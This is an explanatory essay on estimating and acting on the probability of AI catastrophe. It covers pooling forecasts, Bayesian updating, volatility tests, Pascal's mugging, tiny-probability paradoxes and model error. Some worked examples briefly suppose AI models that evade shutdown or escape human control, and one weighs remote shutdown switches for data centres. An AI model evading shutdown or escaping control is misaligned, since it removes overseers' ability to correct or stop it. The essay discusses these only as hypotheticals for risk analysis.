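With the arithmetic mean, a committee's conclusion depends on whether it averages before or after reading the report. This happens because the weights stay equal after evidence that favors one group, and the official can correct it by updating them. The finding was more likely if the worried group was right, because that group thought a catastrophe more likely to begin with. By Bayes' rule, she should now give that group a 54.5% chance of being right instead of 50%. If she updates both estimates and averages them with the new weights, she gets 18.3%, the same as if she had averaged first and then updated.

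The geometric mean of odds has its own problems. If one person says 0%, as Huang did about 2030, the pooled estimate is 0% no matter how many others disagree. Tiny estimates also have a large effect. If the skeptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. People are bad at distinguishing between such small probabilities. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction caused by AI changed by a factor of 600,000.

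Both rules also always give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which is wrong if two forecasters have separate evidence pointing the same way. For example, the two experts who started at 10% moved to 15% and 20%, and their estimates combined to 28%. The official should ask where people got their numbers before she chooses a rule, because a shared source, separate evidence and a disagreement call for different treatment.

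### How a wide range can mislead the person who holds it

Someone whose estimate ranges from 1% to 50% can always pick a number that supports the conclusion they already want. They can cite 50% when they want a ban and 1% when the ban would affect their own company. The same thing can happen with a precise estimate. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the writer assigned probabilities to 11 claims, such as that AI won't be a physical threat, each of which would rule out an AI catastrophe if true. The result was 37.5%, which "seemed far too high", so the writer lowered it.

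Lowering the figure may have been sensible, since a surprising answer can reveal a mistake in the inputs, and other people's lower estimates are some evidence. But the writer should have been equally willing to raise a figure that seemed too low. One way to test this is to decide how much a calculation will count, say half, before seeing its result.

A range can also be so wide that no event could count against it. If a forecaster says "10 to 90%" about each of 20 events, anywhere from 2 to 18 of them could happen and still fit her estimates. If she had said 20% each time, she would expect about four, and 12 would be strong evidence that she was wrong. She should at least change her range when she learns something. Evidence that halves the odds should turn 10–90% into about 5–82%. If she keeps saying "10 to 90%" after several such findings, she isn't using the evidence.

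Other people with wide ranges put off deciding until the range lies wholly above or below the break-even probability, which may never happen. The official can ease her worry about choosing wrongly by calculating how much expected value the wrong vote would lose. On her scale, the law adds 52.5 × *p* − 5 points of expected value, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without it. If *p* is really 9%, voting for the law loses only about 0.3 points. If it is 1%, voting for it loses 4.5 points, and if it is 50%, voting against it loses 21. So a close call is a poor reason for a long delay, because both votes then have nearly the same expected value.

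An official whose estimate ranges widely can also end up basing every decision on the top of the range, much as the most worried member can decide every vote when she represents her ignorance with a committee of probabilities. If she puts the risk at 12.5%, she should accept a law that halves it as long as the good future would still be worth at least 93 out of 100. If she puts it at 50%, she should accept the law even if that future would be worth only 67. Someone who makes the second choice to "play it safe" is acting as if the chance were 50%. She also can't use the top of the range for every outcome. If she uses 50% for an AI catastrophe when she votes on AI and 60% for a poor future without one when she votes on welfare, her probabilities for two outcomes that can't both happen add up to 110%.

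### How much an estimate should move

An estimate may vary over time because someone is learning, or only because her moods change. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith applies to fear the rule that a present estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones. If people have properly taken the danger into account, meeting a much stronger AI model should not, on average, make them more frightened than they are now.

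He also explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the rule allows people to predict the *direction* in which their estimate will move. The official gives a 15% chance of catastrophe by October 2051. If the danger is the same every year and nothing happens for five years, her estimate should fall to about 12%, because only 20 years remain. She can be about 97% sure in advance that it will fall this way. The small chance of a catastrophe in those five years, which would raise her estimate to 100%, balances the likely fall.

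The rule does limit the chance of a large rise. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think their estimate has more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of going up tenfold. The official's colleague has said that if testers find AI models that can evade shutdown, he will go from 0.015% to 0.15%. He must therefore give that discovery at most a 10% chance. If he gives it a 30% chance, as she does, either his present estimate is too low or he has exaggerated how much the discovery would move him.

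Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the same idea into a test of volatility. They measure two things:

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate.
- *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement in an estimate (its squared change) equals the expected fall in uncertainty (the probability times one minus the probability). For example, when the official learns the answer to her question about models that can evade shutdown, her estimate has a 30% chance of rising from 15% to 22% and a 70% chance of falling to 12%. Her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.07² + 0.7 × 0.03² = 0.0021. Her uncertainty is now 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and will average 0.1254 once she knows the answer, which is also a fall of 0.0021.

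The average squared change in her estimate equals the average fall in her uncertainty because both depend only on how far her later estimates spread around the present one. If her present estimate is *p* and her next is *q*, the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty, from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*², is the same amount.

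Suppose someone starts at 20%. Her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and since it can't fall below zero, her total lifetime movement should average at most 0.16. She drops to 10%, rises to 40% after reading an alarming report, then returns to 10% after talking to a skeptic. The first drop adds 0.1² = 0.01 and the two swings between 10% and 40% add 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so she has moved by 0.19. Her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.16 to 0.09.

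This doesn't prove that she was irrational, because 0.16 is the limit on an average and a single path can exceed it. Someone who updates perfectly has at most an 89% chance of falling from 20% to 10%, then a 25% chance of rising to 40%, and then a 67% chance of returning to 10%. The chance of all three is at most about 15%, which isn't rare. But each further round trip from 10% to 40% and back has at most a one in six chance. A second would bring the total down to about 2.5% and a third to 0.4%, at which point mood or company explains the swings better than evidence does.

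The test is more useful for groups, since luck averages out when many people forecast many unrelated questions. But if the questions are all about AI, one surprising year could push everyone's movement above the limit at once.

The official's 0.1275 of uncertainty also allows for many small changes. A change of one percentage point uses only 0.0001, so it would take 1,275 of them to use it all, or about one a week until October 2051. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* makes a similar argument. One reader questioned its assumption that beliefs about AI follow a random walk, in which each small step is independent of the last. That is a fair objection to the weekly schedule, but the theorem's limit on her total expected movement holds whether the evidence arrives gradually or all at once. If she learned the answer tomorrow, her estimate would jump to 100% or 0%,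 and her expected movement would still be 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275.

The test misses almost everything when estimates are very low. It would count the colleague's rise from 0.015% to 0.15% as only about 0.000002, even though his estimate would be ten times as high. Carlsmith's limit on large rises is the better check for him.

### Getting a steadier number

Mood alone can use up the official's whole allowance. Suppose her considered estimate stays at 15%, but each day's mood typically adds or subtracts five percentage points. The squared difference between two days' estimates then averages 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If she writes down a new estimate every week, she will record more than 0.1275 of movement in about six months without learning anything.

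Averaging would help a person whose estimates vary. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then surprised them by asking for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person when the second guess came immediately, and about a third as much when it came after three weeks, probably because people had partly forgotten their first answers.

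In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tested a way to make a second guess more useful. They asked people to date historical events, then to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy more than it did for people who guessed twice without these instructions.

The official could estimate the chance of catastrophe once a month without looking at her earlier answers, and each time begin by listing reasons why her usual figure might be wrong. Averaging the answers will cancel some of the effect of her mood. It won't correct a mistake she makes every time, such as trusting a poor comparison with extinct human species. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and neither shows which kind of average to use when estimates vary by a factor of ten.

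Her monthly estimates are comparable only if they all use the same definition of catastrophe, the same end date of October 2051 and the same assumption that the law doesn't pass. If she asked about "the next 25 years" each time, the end date would move forward every month, and she couldn't tell whether her estimate had changed because of the later date or because she had changed her mind.

She should also date each estimate and write down her reasons, because people remember their own forecasts badly. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the students to recall their answers, and many overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An official without a record could easily come to believe that her estimate had always been 30%.

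This work is worthwhile only if the range includes the break-even probability, which is 9.5% for the licensing law. Someone whose range is 10–90% can already decide on the law, and so can someone whose range is 0.001–1%. Someone at 1–50% can't yet, but she only needs to work out whether the chance is above 9.5%, not whether it is 20% or 40%. The quickest way may be to study whatever accounts for the difference between her 1% and her 50%.

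## Whether to act on a small chance of catastrophe

The official's colleague puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.015%, so far below the licensing law's break-even probability that he can vote no without working out a better figure. But if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths. Some people think he ought to do something about a risk of that size, while others think that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is a trick that can justify almost anything.

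### The chance of making a difference

The chance that a catastrophe happens is different from the chance that a particular action prevents it. The student's 20% chance of a bad AI future isn't small. But suppose a career in AI safety would lower it by 1 in 10 million, from 20% to 19.99999%. The student's career would then almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

If everyone dies in the bad future, though, that career would save 800 lives on average (8 billion divided by 10 million). Someone who maximizes expected lives saved should choose AI safety over a career in medicine that would save 50 lives for certain, as long as the AI safety career's chance of preventing the catastrophe is above 1 in 160 million.

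A high p(doom) doesn't show that the student's work is worthwhile. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting Earth, shouting at it wouldn't lower that chance. The official's law would cut the risk from 15% to 7.5%. Even if her vote had only a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether the law passes, voting for it would lower the risk by 0.075 percentage points, 7,500 times as much as the student's whole career would.

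When many people work toward the same result, each usually has only a tiny chance of changing it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of voting, which a rule of ignoring every one-in-a-million chance would exclude. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 10 million voters and a *k* of 5, that is 1 in 2 million. If the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of the country's 15 million residents, the vote has an expected value of a twentieth of a cent to the voter but $7,500 to the residents as a whole.

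Suppose a $1 billion research program would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each $100 then lowers it by an average of 1 in a billion, which amounts to eight expected lives saved in a population of eight billion. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the comments on his post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky argues that the $100 donation would be a wager of this kind only if the *whole* program had a tiny chance of working. This is a good argument as long as the donation adds to the program's chances. If the program is short of ideas rather than money, another $100 may do nothing.

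### Ordinary precautions

People routinely act on chances much smaller than 10%. A homeowner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $400,000 house to fire this year has an expected loss of $400, but may sensibly pay $600 for insurance because losing the house would be ruinous. Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, so a smoke alarm, which helps prevent deaths, is a better comparison.

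Price (2023) states the principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterward put the chance at about 1 in 100.

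Price suggests that AI should meet a stricter standard, and starts from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

That standard works better for deciding which risks to investigate than for deciding how much to give up to remove them. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 in 10 million chance of death is worth $1 per person. That would pay for a lot of research, but it wouldn't justify shutting down an industry.

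Price also thinks the burden of proof should fall mainly on people who want to set the risk aside. Emergency rooms examine many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden on people who want restrictions. Their rule may still be right for some measures, such as banning a developer's product, which does serious harm if the ban is a mistake. Paying for safety research is more like admitting a patient for tests, because it does much less harm if the danger turns out not to be real.

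In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to convince Enrico Fermi that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited about it. Fermi later oversaw the building of the first nuclear reactor.

Yudkowsky tells this story in his post and calls 10% "much too high to drop" from a major strategic decision. He is usually willing to drop a one-time chance of 0.1%, and thinks anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed. A reader joked that such a person is doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. But if 10,000 people each pursue an unrelated 1 in 10,000 chance, at least one will probably succeed, so a society might want some people to do this even though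 nearly all will fail.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked, put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%, but never at one in a sextillion. So it is wrong to accuse them of relying on a tiny chance of catastrophe. Their own influence on the outcome may still be tiny, and they would need to defend their estimate of it separately.

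### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates why we might be suspicious of acting on a tiny chance of a huge outcome. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, a net gain of 99, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he maximizes expected happy days. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

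Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that the bigger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. Bostrom's Pascal reasons the same way earlier in the story when he says the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less likely to come true, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This is plausible for money, because the mugger may not have 20,000 livres, but less so for magic, since someone who could grant 10 quadrillion happy days could presumably grant 1,000 quadrillion as easily.

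Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about AI. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they object to treating extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, including simulated people. If the future could contain 10^30 lives, a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving it would be worth 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10^20 from a chance a million times smaller, so nobody could say whether an action was worth taking.

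Narayanan and Kapoor also object that even a 1% risk to everyone alive today would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But this is no longer a case of Pascal's mugging, because counting only the living limits the stakes enough that tiny probabilities stop mattering. A 1 in 10^20 chance of saving everyone is then worth less than a ten-billionth of a life. A 1% risk has an expected loss of 80 million lives, which a government can compare with the cost of a policy. Their better objection is that nobody has justified the 1% figure.

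### The devil's 50,000 offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any rule that accepts ordinary precautions and refuses the mugger has an unwelcome consequence. In its example, you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with a slightly lower chance of working. He then keeps making similar offers.

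| Trades made | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but if you make all 50,000 you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of these features:

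- *Recklessness*: however good a certain prize is, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some larger finite prize is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's offers. If a ranking isn't timid, another trade is always worth making, and enough small steps will bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the ranking is also transitive, it must place the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. Someone who maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

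Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. A timid person might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas start from the 10% chance and improve it in steps. After one step, success saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the other. After two, it saves 100,000 or 998. Each step multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the rare one by one. After 1,000 steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. The timid person has to say that at least one of these steps wasn't an improvement.

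For timid people, the value of saving lives today may also depend on ancient history. If value has an upper limit and the happy lives of ancient Egyptians brought the world close to it, saving people today would add very little. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks implications like this are worse than recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His paper *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how much good more lives can add should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

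Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. For example, jurors are just as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a tiny chance can't matter, but it is just as good a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a chance is 1 in 10^100 and not 1 in 10^120. A fanatic's decision can depend on that difference. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless people will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

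In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by suggesting that we do without decision theory where it gives bad results, as people did for most of history. That is a reasonable way to handle the devil case, though it would help to know where the theory stops working. The official doesn't need to know this, because her 15% isn't tiny and her scores for the possible futures aren't astronomical, so she could vote for her law whether she was reckless or timid.

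### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose that people ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. As Monton presents it, the proposal would let Pascal keep his wallet. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a version in which the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of the least likely one. This deals with certain infinite games that interest Smith, but Pascal would still have to pay the mugger.

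If we ignore risks below a threshold, which risks we ignore depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the official ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. A 1% chance of catastrophe is well above that. But if she divides it into 1,000 equally likely stories about how the catastrophe might happen, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000, and she would ignore all of them even though the total risk is still 1%. Someone who opposed a precaution could therefore defeat it by asking for the risk to be described in more detail.

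Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which people rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two ends of the ranking, except to break ties. If the official ignores the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%, she drops at most the ten worst of the 1,000 stories. The rest still add up to nearly 1%, so splitting the catastrophe into stories no longer makes it disappear. But Beckstead and Thomas think this version leads to an especially extreme form of timidity.

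Even this version can fail when a danger is spread across many decisions. Suppose a regulator ignores the worst 0.1% of outcomes, and 100 developers each ask to release a system with a separate 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator would ignore the danger every time, although the releases together carry a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. The regulator should apply the threshold to all 100 releases together, but then someone has to decide which releases to group. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post that seeks a principled threshold, acknowledges that its answer is still somewhat arbitrary.

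### When the calculation may be wrong

A tiny probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe when an expert calculates that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The expert has really given the chance of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

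P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the expert's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, it would be much more likely that the argument was flawed than that the argument was sound and a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

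The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on getting them right. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone makes an arithmetic mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

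The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a more extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance that the collider would create a disastrous black hole below 1 in 10^40. The physics behind that number is surely far more likely than that to be wrong. Even if the chance of an error were only one in a million, and the chance of disaster given an error were one in a billion, the total would be 1 in 10^15, which is 10^25 times the physicist's upper limit.

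A flaw in an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than the expert calculated. But when the estimate is already one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. A second, independent argument provides a lot of reassurance. If two independent arguments each give one in a billion and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million cases. If the risk in those cases is 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion.

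The possibility of mistaken reasoning matters much more for the colleague than for the official. Suppose he admits a 10% chance that his argument for 0.015% is mistaken, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 5% if it were. His overall probability should then be about 0.51%, or 34 times his original figure. He can still vote against the licensing law, but his estimate is above the 0.24% at which spending on safety starts to be justified in Jones's model. If the official admits a 10% chance that her own reasoning is mistaken, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% in that case, her estimate falls only from 15% to 13.6%.

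The chance of model error doesn't mean Pascal has to pay the mugger, though. His reasons for doubting the mugger may contain a mistake, but finding one wouldn't give him evidence of magic. The formula includes the probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails, and sometimes that is tiny too.

### High risk and a short future

Arguments that place enormous value on preventing extinction usually assume that humanity could last for a very long time. But if the risk of extinction is high in every century, a long future is unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

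In a simple model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*. If people survive this century, the expected value of it and all later ones is *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + …, which equals *v*/*r*. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but makes the expected future shorter.

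Halving this century's risk is then worth half a century, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Removing one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth one century if the risk is 1% in every century, but a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%. Higher risk also makes halving less valuable if later centuries are better than this one. The last column of the table assumes that the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

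| Risk of extinction | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one | Value of halving this century's risk, equal centuries | The same, improving centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% in every century | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20% now, 0.1% in every later century | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

(Both value columns use this century's value as the unit.)

The last row shows that someone who believes the risk is high can still place enormous value on reducing it, but only if they think this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be much safer, perhaps because well-behaved AI would help prevent other disasters. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk would then be enormously valuable, but doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons for this belief.

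His argument is a strong reply to people who combine a high p(doom) with astronomical numbers of future lives. It doesn't affect the student's estimate of 800 expected lives, because that estimate counted only people alive now.

### Futures where effort matters

Someone with little influence may do best to concentrate on the futures where their influence is greatest. The student could, for example, divide the possibilities as Anthropic did in 2023.

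| How hard is it to make AI safe? | Weight | Chance that the student's work prevents catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult but achievable | 30% | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Impossible | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The student can affect the outcome only in the middle row, so it makes sense to choose research projects as if AI safety were difficult but achievable, even though the student thinks this is probably false. They should still use all three weights for other decisions, such as whether to save for old age, and when giving their p(doom).

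This reasoning can easily turn into wishful thinking. An engineer might assume that safety is achievable, that AI companies will cooperate, that a clear warning will come in time, and that governments will act on it. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all four hold in only 0.8% of futures. If the engineer's plan would lower the risk by ten percentage points in those futures and do nothing in the others, it would lower the overall risk by about 0.08 points. A duller plan that lowers the risk by one point in half of all futures would lower the overall risk by 0.5 points, about six times as much.

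People may also judge their influence by what they already know how to do. The student wrote zero in the "impossible" row because technical research can't help if nobody can make AI safe. But campaigning for a ban might help, so the zero applies only to technical research. Before dismissing a future as hopeless, the student should consider what someone with different skills would do in it.

### Before acting on a branch or dropping it

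Suppose the official sees a 0.1% chance that an AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe by 2031. A proposed law would require large data centers to install remote shutdown switches, and she thinks this would halve the chance. On her 100-point scale, the switches are worth 0.05 points.

She should first ask how much the switches would lower the value of a good future. Halving the chance of catastrophe is worth 0.05 points, so the switches are worth having if they lower that value by only 0.01 points. A ban on large data centers that also halved the chance but lowered the value by five points would do 100 times as much harm as good, so the same small probability wouldn't justify it.

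Next she can ask which choices she could undo. There is a good case for installing the switches before the evidence is complete, because a later legislature can remove them but nobody can reverse extinction. A ban might be much harder to reverse if companies move abroad or the agency enforcing it becomes powerful. If she decides to ignore this branch, she can keep that choice reversible by setting a date to look at it again.

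Evidence matters too, even when it is weak. Tests of whether AI models evade shutdown could raise or lower her 0.1% estimate. But Pascal can't think of anything he might observe tomorrow that would distinguish a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of magic from a chance a thousand times smaller. When no possible observation bears on a tiny probability, there is little reason to base a decision on that number rather than another.

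Finally, she should look for opposite effects of about the same size. Hostile hackers might use the switches to turn off hospitals' computers or the AI systems that defend a country's networks. When effects are extremely unlikely, there may be no way to tell which direction is likelier. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example that the main effect of someone's life might be to make a stranger late home from work, so that he fathers a genius he wouldn't otherwise have had. The delay could as easily prevent a genius, so without evidence either way, such possibilities roughly cancel out.

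The student's work differs because there are reasons to expect both help and harm, and they needn't be equal. AI safety research might also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. The 1 in 10 million could be a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe minus a 2 in 10 million chance of causing one. If the chance of causing one were 4 in 10 million, the career would cause a net 800 expected deaths instead of preventing 800, and the student should choose medicine.
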